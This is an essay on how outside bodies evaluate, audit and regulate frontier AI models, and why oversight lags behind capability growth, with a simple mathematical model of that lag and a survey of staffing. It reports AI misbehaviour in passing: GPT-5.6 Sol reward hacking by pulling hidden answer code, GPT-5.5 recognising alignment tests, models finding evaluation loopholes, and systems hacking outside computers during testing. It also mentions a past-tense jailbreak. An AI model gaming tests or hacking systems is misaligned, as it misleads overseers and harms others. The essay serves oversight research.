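# Designing AI oversight institutions that learn more slowly than AI capabilities change

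## Who checks frontier AI models, and how

Oversight of frontier AI means outside checks on what the most capable AI models can do and whether the companies that build them keep them safe. The term "oversight body" covers the government institutes, regulators and independent research groups that do this work. Most of these bodies are only a few years old and have had to invent their methods while the models kept changing.

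A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the leading edge of ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore drop out of the category without changing, as the leading edge advances. The paper defines the frontier by ability rather than computing power or money spent because ability is more closely related to the risks.

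Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models, mostly keep the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) private, and sell access over the internet. Others, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and test the model without the company's permission.

### Evaluations, audits and investigations

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Outside groups tested GPT-5 for abilities such as planning laboratory work, attacking computer systems and working for long stretches unaided, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Tendencies need a different kind of test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as a research assistant in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage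 safety research. Evaluators can do some of this work with an ordinary customer's access, and nobody is required to act on the results.

An audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices, using non-public information. Brundage and colleagues divide it into two parts. The auditor verifies particular claims, such as how much computing power a training run used, and judges the company's systems and practices against a standard. To do this, the auditor needs records of decisions, interviews with staff and sometimes access to the model's internals. Unless a law requires the audit, the auditor's rights come from a contract with the company.

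An audit proves more when the auditor takes less on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company supplies to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels out of reach for now. They wrote that frontier auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, but they counted an outside review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples at the lowest level.

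Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the word "audit" fits yet. An auditor needs a definite claim to check, but AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. The objection is strong for that danger but weaker for simpler matters, such as who inside a company can copy the model's weights, which an auditor can check using methods from other industries.

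A regulator is a public authority with legal power over the companies it oversees, and it investigates whether they have met their legal obligations. The clearest case in AI is the European Union's AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers the office gained on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't settle the matter, or if a panel of scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market. These powers, which no evaluator or private auditor can match, are backed by fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

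### The main oversight bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation, not a regulator, inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, advises ministers and allied governments on what it finds, and publishes Inspect, software that others can use to run their own evaluations.

Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. According to NIST, it began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It changed its name again in autumn 2026, and its NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its documents now use "SI" where they used to have "AI", and the new name does not narrow its work to machines cleverer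 than people. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also promotes the industry it tests, since its mandate includes defending American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

The European Commission set up the EU AI Office in January 2024, some months before the AI Act came into force. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists supervising general-purpose models as the Office's specific responsibility in its policy database, alongside a wider role speaking for the EU on AI policy. The Office is the only regulator among the bodies introduced here.

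METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It tries to determine whether developers are on track to lose control of them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

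Apollo Research focuses on scheming, which roughly means a model covertly working against the people in charge of it. Apollo looks for models trying to subvert the controls on them or their successors.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank, in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that it aims to work out how to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal.

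### An outside evaluation, step by step

METR has documented its procedure better than most evaluators. Its best-known evaluation measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon may itself need only minutes for a two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the general sequence of steps, and its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June (METR, 2026), shows what happened in one case.

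An outside evaluator first needs access to the model. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without its usual restrictions. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons towards an answer. OpenAI provided a set-up guide and answered METR's questions about risk inside the company. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement. Evaluators of an unreleased model also have to build access controls and deal with unfamiliar behaviour in the connection to the company's servers.

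Next, METR's staff connect the model to a scaffold, or harness, the software that gives the model its tools, returns the results to it and keeps it working from step to step. They try several arrangements on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures caused by the set-up rather than the model. Evaluators use the term elicitation for drawing out a model's abilities in this way, and it can change scores considerably. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test of hacking skill in which a tenfold increase in the amount of text the model could process improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the largest allowance AISI tried. Such a score therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model, and gives only a lower limit on what the model can do.

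METR then runs the full test, which has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, separate from the practice set. The model attempts each task six times within fixed limits, for a total of about a thousand runs. METR has to restart some runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty. It has already estimated how long the tasks take people, mostly by paying experts to do them. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to those times, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

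People have to check how the model succeeded before anyone can trust that number. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, METR's staff flag others by hand, and several reviewers then decide which scores to change. They mainly look for reward hacking, where a model earns the score without doing the intended work. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

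The result depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend in capabilities and partly on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

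Reviewers also look for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research made clear to GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of those runs its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, against none in the comparison runs. A reviewer who saw only the answers would have missed those signs.

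Before METR could publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it. The informal understanding was that they were checking for confidential material, and METR states that the review changed no conclusion or emphasis. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that rested on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. OpenAI's published sample contracts set similar terms for outside testers, who need written approval before they publish and must keep even the outputs of an unreleased model confidential.

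### Where the developer's consent comes in

The developer's consent matters most at the start and end of this process. An evaluator cannot test an unreleased model, remove its safeguards or read its private reasoning unless the developer agrees, and in OpenAI's case cannot publish what it learned that way without approval. In between, the evaluator decides how to test the model, with some influence from the developer. OpenAI, for example, asks those who measure its models' capabilities to include at least one baseline run in Codex, its own agent software. The advice is sensible because many customers will use Codex, but it comes from the company being tested.

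Evaluators can do more on their own after a model is released. METR lists fifteen model evaluation reports and marks twelve as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese systems with published weights. The American centre has also evaluated DeepSeek's open-weight models. Evaluators don't need the developer's permission for this work, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

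Testing before release remains mostly voluntary. The American centre works through voluntary agreements, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with both the American and British institutes as voluntary. Brundage and colleagues found that participation in outside assessment was concentrated among a few developers, and that evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. The EU AI Office can compel access to a model, but that power doesn't ensure that every model is examined before it goes on sale.

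Testing the finished model also leaves some risks unchecked. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before the public sees it, and that others depend on the monitoring and controls around the model. It proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as an employee. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot of this approach with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's team is to follow models through training, testing and internal use for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work.

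Those limits drew criticism at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The pilot does give outsiders more access than they would get by connecting to a finished model, but OpenAI still decides how much.

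Even if every developer freely granted access to its models, an oversight body would still have to learn about each model before judging it. It must guess what the model might be able to do, build tasks hard enough to show it, find the set-up that brings it out and recognise the model's particular ways of cheating. Developers keep changing their models during this work. If they do so faster than the overseers learn, the overseers will judge the newest models by what they understood about older ones, and readers may be unable to tell the resulting reports from sound ones.

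## What it means for an overseer to learn more slowly than models change

People who say that oversight cannot keep up with AI may mean any of four delays: the time it takes to hire and train people, build a test, examine one model, or change a rule. These delays have different causes, and shortening one may not shorten the others.

### Four delays

Hiring and training determine what an oversight body can notice. It needs people who understand both current models and a particular area of risk, such as computer intrusion or virology. Those people then have to spend time with a model to learn where it is strong and how it cheats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, found that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research.

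Evaluators build a test once and use it on many models. The delay comes from writing hard enough tasks and, in METR's case, measuring how long people take to do them. The test is useful until models score too high for it to show an upper limit to their ability.

An overseer starts its examination again with each release, from the test runs to the developer's review of the report. Even with skilled staff and a good test, it can publish its findings after the developer has moved on to a newer model.

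Rules change most slowly. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Some current rules, for example, apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to get better results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, and a training threshold doesn't count that extra computation. Evaluators can allow for this in their next test, but the threshold stays the same until someone amends the rule.

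A government may legislate quickly but require a test that nobody has built. Even when evaluators have excellent tests, the law may still describe an earlier kind of model.

### From Collingridge's dilemma to the evaluation gap

This worry predates modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that society can steer a technology most easily while it is new, but at that stage knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing and its effects become evident only as people build it into products and use it widely.

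Collingridge advised people to keep several options open and to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily, rather than rely on better prediction. By that standard, selling access to a model over the internet is safer than publishing its weights, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. But the advice depends on someone discovering the mistake in time. In the technologies Collingridge studied, such as nuclear power and system-built tower blocks, late lessons still applied to the plants and buildings in use. By the time overseers learn a lesson about an AI model, its developer may already have replaced it.

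Later writers put more weight on the speed of law. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, called the law's lag behind technology the "pacing problem". In the book, Gary Marchant, a law professor, gave two reasons for it. The first is that lawmakers write as if circumstances will not change. The US Congress, for instance, tied some air quality duties to the existing ozone standard, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to keep revising that standard. The second is that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the writer Larry Downes, who put the problem more bluntly, saying that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and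 legal systems change incrementally.

Marchant's remedies included faster rulemaking, laws that expire unless renewed, and compulsory periodic reviews. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recommended "soft law" for AI, meaning codes, standards and guidelines that no court enforces directly. These are quicker to write and easier to abandon. But Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez examined 634 such programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. These remedies mainly address the delay in changing rules, and do much less for an evaluator who doesn't yet understand the model. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) applies Marchant's idea to enforcing the EU's AI rules as well as writing them.

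Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that the technology keeps changing while the evidence comes in.

The other idea is the "evaluation gap", which means that a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. Some tests fail to measure the ability they are named after, because a model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Some faults appear only in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or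 giving unsafe medical advice. The warmer models' benchmark scores were still similar to those of the more reliable versions. Testers also cannot anticipate every way of wording a request. In another study, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

The evaluation gap concerns whether a test is valid, so even a new test can have this problem, and faster work would not remove it. But the gap makes delay worse, because people often learn that a test predicted badly by watching the model in use, and by then there may be a newer model to judge.

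Several observers think oversight is falling further behind AI capabilities. Jake Taylor, who set up the American centre at NIST and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, describes a widening "verification asymmetry" between fast-growing capabilities and the capacity to check them in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which also refers to a "widening gap" between what AI can do and how ready people are to manage it. Neither measures capability and oversight on a common scale, so it is hard to know what "widening" amounts to. A little mathematics helps show what would have to be true for the gap to widen.

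### A simple model of the lag

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of any real oversight body. Let C be the capability of the newest models on a logarithmic scale, so that each increase of one unit means a doubling. C rises at a rate g, measured in doublings per month. Let E be the level of capability that the oversight body can competently assess, on the same scale. Suppose the body learns faster the further behind it is:

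dE/dt = k(C − E)

Here k is the body's learning rate, and 1/k is a length of time. If models stopped improving, the body would close about 63 percent of the remaining gap in each period of 1/k.

Write L for the gap, C − E. Models widen it at rate g and the body narrows it at rate kL, so:

dL/dt = g − kL

The gap stops changing when kL equals g, so it settles at g/k. If it starts smaller, models pull ahead until it grows to that size, and if it starts larger, the body catches up until it shrinks to that size. Models advance by g/k in 1/k months, so once the gap has settled, the body's knowledge stays 1/k months out of date.

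Suppose that capability doubles every four months and that 1/k is six months. Then g is a quarter of a doubling per month, and the gap settles at 1.5 doublings, which puts the body six months behind. If the newest model had a METR time horizon of 16 hours, meaning it could complete 16-hour tasks half the time, the body could competently assess models with time horizons up to about 5.7 hours. If capability doubled every two months instead, the body would still be six months behind, but the gap would settle at three doublings and the body's limit would be two hours.

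The gap, in doublings, for other combinations is:

| Capability doubles every | 1/k = 3 months | 1/k = 6 months | 1/k = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 months | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

If g and k hold steady, a slow learner stays a fixed distance behind. The gap keeps widening only if g keeps rising or k keeps falling.

There is some evidence that g has risen. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, reports that METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Its updated figures implied a doubling about every four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and every three months for the 2025 models alone. A single increase in g like this widens the gap to a new fixed size.

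Continuous acceleration is worse. If g rises steadily from one doubling every four months to one every two months over a year, and by the same amount again the following year, the body that starts 1.5 doublings behind will be about 2.4 doublings behind after one year and 3.8 after two. The gap keeps growing for as long as the acceleration lasts. Measured in time, the body stays between five and six months behind throughout, so if it reported its lag only in months, readers would see no deterioration.

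### Is the lag unavoidable?

The case for saying that an oversight body must always trail the newest models rests on three premises:

1. People take a long time to become competent at judging a given kind of model.
2. Developers change what models can do faster than people acquire that competence.
3. Knowledge of older models loses value for judging newer ones.

All three are needed. If old knowledge kept its full value, for example, the body could accumulate it and eventually catch up. In the mathematical model, any positive g and any finite k leave a gap. Inspectors in any changing industry also lag behind it, so the important questions are whether the lag is large and whether it grows.

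**Expertise forms slowly.** The best objection to this premise is that much of the delay comes from starting late. In the introduction to the book by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland argues that law will master an applied technology more easily if it follows the underlying science from early on, instead of waiting until shortly before a product appears. Oversight bodies can also recruit people who learned about frontier models at the companies, or place staff inside a company while it trains a model, as Apollo is doing in OpenAI's pilot. These steps do raise k, but they help most in the first months of a new body or a new subject. A recruit's inside knowledge starts going out of date the day they leave the company, and even an embedded evaluator needs time working with a new model to understand it. The premise still holds, but "slowly" could mean weeks for an established team and years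 for a government office starting from nothing.

**Capability changes faster**, though progress might slow down. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent speed to companies rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Companies cannot keep multiplying that amount once it makes up a large share of their total computing power, so the post's best guess was that the pace would return towards the seven-month doubling in 2026 or 2027. It also acknowledged that progress might accelerate further if AI speeds up AI research. Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown, a steady pace and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030.

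A slowdown would shrink the lag but not eliminate it. If time horizons doubled every seven months and 1/k stayed at six months, the body would be about 0.9 doublings behind instead of 1.5, but its knowledge would be just as old. A stronger form of the objection is that time horizons mostly measure coding, which the companies work on especially hard, so overseers of other abilities may face slower progress. *METR Time Horizons* finds that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, also became about twice as fast in early 2024. The acceleration was therefore probably not confined to METR's tasks, although this does not show how fast any particular danger is growing.

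**Old knowledge loses value.** This is the weakest premise. A team that has examined ten models knows how to set up the software around a model, how to recognise reward hacking and which of a company's assurances need checking, and most of that knowledge still applies to the eleventh.

The legal scholar Dickinson (2026) makes a more radical version of the objection in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that law should not try to keep up with technology at all. General rules about fraud, negligence, contract and defamation covered the printing press and the elevator, and on this view courts can gradually extend them to AI. Legislators who hurry to write special rules must guess how the technology will develop. They may lock in early designs, and the largest companies will tend to shape the rules in their own favour. Some experience supports Dickinson. Italy's data protection authority used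 existing privacy law to act against ChatGPT about four months after its launch, whereas EU lawmakers, who had been working on the AI Act since 2021, took about a year after the launch to agree on it.

General law reduces the delay in changing rules, but a judge still has to find out what a model did and why. American trial judges must check that expert scientific evidence rests on a valid method, so a court hearing a case about an AI system needs a witness who understands that system, and the witness may be as far behind as any evaluator. Bengio and colleagues also note that harms from AI can be difficult to trace to particular design choices, and that many companies and users may share responsibility for them. Courts are also slow. In the American government's case against Microsoft, the appeals court remarked in 2001 that it was judging conduct from six years earlier, which it thought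 close to an eternity in the computer industry. Dickinson's approach suits harms that a court can identify and compensate afterwards, but it is a poor fit for the gravest dangers that evaluators test for, such as help with biological weapons, where there may be nobody to compensate or no way to undo the damage.

There is also evidence that some evaluation methods become less useful as AI changes. At an event on the AI Index, the measurement specialist Elham Tabassi pointed out that common evaluation frameworks come from the physical world, where the things being measured are stable and predictable. AI agents pass work to one another, so errors compound, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. An evaluator's judgement and working habits may still apply to such systems even when particular tests do not.

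The mathematical model can account for this by having the oversight body lose competence over time. If changes in AI models reduce the body's competence by 0.05 doublings a month, the gap in the main example settles at 1.8 instead of 1.5. The gap would still be 1.5 if all of the body's competence carried over to new models.

The argument also has an unstated premise, that judging a model requires abilities that grow with the model's own. That isn't always true, because someone can verify a proof they could never have found. Taylor mentions the novel mathematical results that an OpenAI system produced in the summer of 2026, with proofs that others could check independently. If more of what overseers need to know came with proofs they could check, C could get far ahead of E without much harm, and Taylor wants public testing tools to include formal reasoning checks. But that same summer, OpenAI,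 Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had hacked into other organisations' computers during testing, and overseers have no such proof that a model won't do this.

An oversight body that has to learn about each new model will therefore be somewhat behind while models keep improving. The three premises don't imply that this lag will grow. Whether it does depends on whether progress keeps accelerating and whether oversight bodies can learn faster, perhaps by using AI for part of the evaluation.

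### What the model leaves out

The equation optimistically assumes that a body twice as far behind learns twice as fast, but a real body has a limited number of people. Suppose it can learn at most 0.3 doublings' worth of change a month. It can then keep pace with models that double every four months, since they gain only 0.25 doublings a month. If they start to double every two months, they gain 0.5, so the body falls behind by another 0.2 doublings every month, or 2.4 a year, and the gap keeps growing. Such a body might appear to work well until models began to improve faster than it could learn.

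The overseer's learning rate may also fall as models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, which makes reliable testing before release harder. If this lengthened 1/k from six months to nine, the gap would grow from 1.5 doublings to 2.25, even if the speed of progress stayed the same. Tests that become less useful over time would also widen the gap.

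The model also leaves out the time it takes to examine a single system. In the main example, developers gain almost 0.4 doublings between the start of a six-week review and its publication. The lag also depends on which models count as the newest, because companies use systems internally that are more capable than anything they sell. A body that keeps six months behind public releases is nine months behind a company whose internal models are three months ahead of its products. The equation also excludes rule changes, because a body may understand a model perfectly and still have no power to act on what it knows.

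A single number for capability also hides differences between domains. An oversight body may be nearly up to date on hacking and far behind on biology, and an average would describe neither. The number also leaves out what a model tends to do, on which much of the danger depends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) frames the problem as the gap between the capabilities and behaviours that are relevant where people use a system and those that evaluators have adequately characterised. In the equation, a body facing an unchanged model always catches up, but this gap can grow while the model stays the same, for instance when a company connects it to tools or gives it permissions that nobody tested.

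Finally, the model depends on someone being able to measure C. METR's time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of about 24 depending on how it counted cheating. That is over 4.5 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. An evaluator with that much uncertainty could not tell from the time horizon alone whether it was 1.5 doublings behind or three.

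## Staff and expertise in the oversight bodies

An oversight body learns through the people it hires, and the main oversight bodies are small. Their published headcounts overstate how many people can examine a model, because the counts include policy, operations and management staff, as well as recruits who are still learning.

### Headcounts and budgets

The British institute has the largest team. In August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025). In June 2026 the institute reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million per financial year. Its technical staff do research as well as testing, and it lists seven examples of its research areas, from cyber attacks to persuasion. An even split would put about fourteen people in each. In October 2026 the government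 promised the institute a further £120 million over an unspecified period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official as saying that the EU AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July 2026. The two teams most relevant here are AI safety, with 38 people, and regulation and compliance, with 34. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The campaign group SaferAI counts only about 35 people working on enforcement, which is close to the size of either team alone.

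The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all 38 went to the safety and compliance teams, the two teams would have about 110 people combined. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called in December 2024 for at least 200 across the two teams. The office has also gained other duties, such as overseeing AI products built by the same company as the underlying model, so its compliance staff cannot spend all their time on frontier models.

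In July 2026 the American centre had less than a third of the British institute's staff and just over a sixth of its funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If the British institute still had about 250 staff, the American centre had at most about 80. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The funding figures differ mainly because Transformer includes a temporary loan from a federal technology fund.

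Politicians and analysts disagree widely about how much funding the centre needs. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated the cost of the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to the centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would give the centre a legal basis, and an attempt by its Republican sponsor, Congressman Jay Obernolte, to increase the funding in the bill.

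| Amount per year | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most Congress appropriated for fiscal year 2026 |
| $15 million | That appropriation plus half of the $10 million loan, which covers two years |
| $20 million | The amount the House bill would authorise for 2027 to 2032 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a centre that does only the basic work |
| $27 million | The president's budget request for 2027 |
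| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a centre that does everything the plan assigns to it |
| $100 million | Obernolte's proposed amendment, which he withdrew |

Obernolte acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much money the centre needed. IFP gives the most detailed figures, but it assumes that evaluators can use a set of tests for many years before it needs major changes. If tests need replacing sooner, the centre will have to keep paying people to write new ones, and even $84 million may be too little. IFP also estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts.

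AVERI, the new institute for frontier auditing, has only a staffing plan. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that it had raised $7.5 million at its launch and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff.

There appears to be no reliable count of developers' own safety staff to compare with these numbers. Companies also spread safety work across research, security and product teams, so a single figure would depend heavily on whom they included.

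### Why hiring is slow

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. In 2025 the AI Office advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. These salaries are good for most European professions, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The Commission's rigid pay scales also leave managers little room to raise an offer.

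Hiring at the office takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, told Transformer that some candidates take other jobs while they wait. Applicants must be EU citizens, and the office is under pressure to balance its staff among the 27 member countries. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks this balance is a political preference and not a fixed rule. The pool of candidates was already small, and Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that sought-after European specialists often move to the United States or choose cities such as London and Paris over Brussels.

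Senior posts have been especially slow to fill. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported at the end of July 2026 that the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. The office may therefore have gone up to nineteen months after applications closed without its chief source of scientific advice on evaluating models.

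The British government removed several of these obstacles when it set up its institute. It let the institute pay more than normal civil service rates and freed it from much of the bureaucracy. The institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It still could not match the companies' pay, but it recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. The AI Office also made some strong appointments, including one from Google and one from the British institute.

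The comparison suggests that a government can recruit good people without matching companies' pay if it hires quickly and from many countries. But the institute had other advantages. It began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. It is in London, where many AI researchers already live, and it doesn't have to enforce a law. Special hiring rules probably explain part of the institute's faster growth, but nobody has measured how much.

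In the United States, the ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $195,000 in Washington. IFP says the centre will have to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than that, which it can do through special categories of appointment. In March 2026, the centre publicly invited AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). However, the House bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too, because he did not know what the right number was. Security clearance can add a further delay for people who need to see classified material, which IFP wants the centre to draw on when it studies how people use AI abroad.

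### From job advertisement to first evaluation

New AI models can come out while the AI Office is still hiring and training staff, and its latest recruitment gives an idea of how long that takes. By the end of July 2026, the Commission had advertised contract posts in the safety and compliance teams. Politis reports that the Commission expected about 40 positions to become available during 2027, so a successful applicant might start 5 to 17 months after the advertisement. If the recruit then needed six months to learn the tools, help colleagues with their evaluations and become ready to lead one, the whole process would take 11 to 23 months.

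The Chinese developer Z.ai released the model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, according to NIST, and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. If it kept to that interval, it would release about six models before the recruit led an evaluation in the faster case, and about twelve in the slower one. One interval is weak evidence of a company's usual pace. But the AI Office supervises several developers, and five of them releasing models at that rate would release roughly 30 to 60 in the same period.

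The number of releases exaggerates how much the recruit has missed, because many are modest updates. Capability is a better guide. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, the newest models could complete tasks nearly seven times as long as when the Commission advertised the post, or more than fifty times as long in the slower hiring case. The skills in the advertisement might no longer be the ones the office most needed.

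Suppose another body fills a post in three months with an experienced evaluator who needs only one month to settle in. In those four months, Z.ai would release about two models and time horizons would double once. In the AI Office's slower case, about three-quarters of the delay passes before the recruit's first day, so better training could do little to shorten it. The office's existing staff keep working throughout, so slow hiring delays only the extra capacity, which matters most when the number of models or the difficulty of testing them is rising.

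### Turnover and usable expertise

A body can also lose expertise as fast as it hires. None of the three government bodies appears to publish how many staff leave each year, and the available evidence is mostly indirect. Transformer found from public LinkedIn profiles that at least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025. ABC News reports departures from the American centre but gives no number.

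By its own count, the AI Office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. In July 2026 it had 145. Either it hired fewer people than planned or some staff left, but it is unclear from these totals which.

Changes in leadership are easier to follow. In April 2026, the White House removed the American centre's new director within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. In Britain, an interim director led the institute in June 2026. By the end of November, two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had also become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security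 Institute* (2026). These changes don't show whether ordinary evaluators stay, but a body without a settled leader will find it harder to decide whom to hire.

Keeping staff for longer gives a team more people who can lead evaluations without adding posts. As a rough calculation, suppose a team has 40 posts, each post stands empty for five months whenever someone leaves, and each recruit needs six months before leading an evaluation. If people stay for two years, each post is fully productive for 18 months out of every 29, so on average about 25 people can lead an evaluation. If people stay for four years, about 32 can, a gain equivalent to seven evaluators. The calculation leaves out the time that experienced staff spend teaching recruits, which would make the advantage of longer stays greater.

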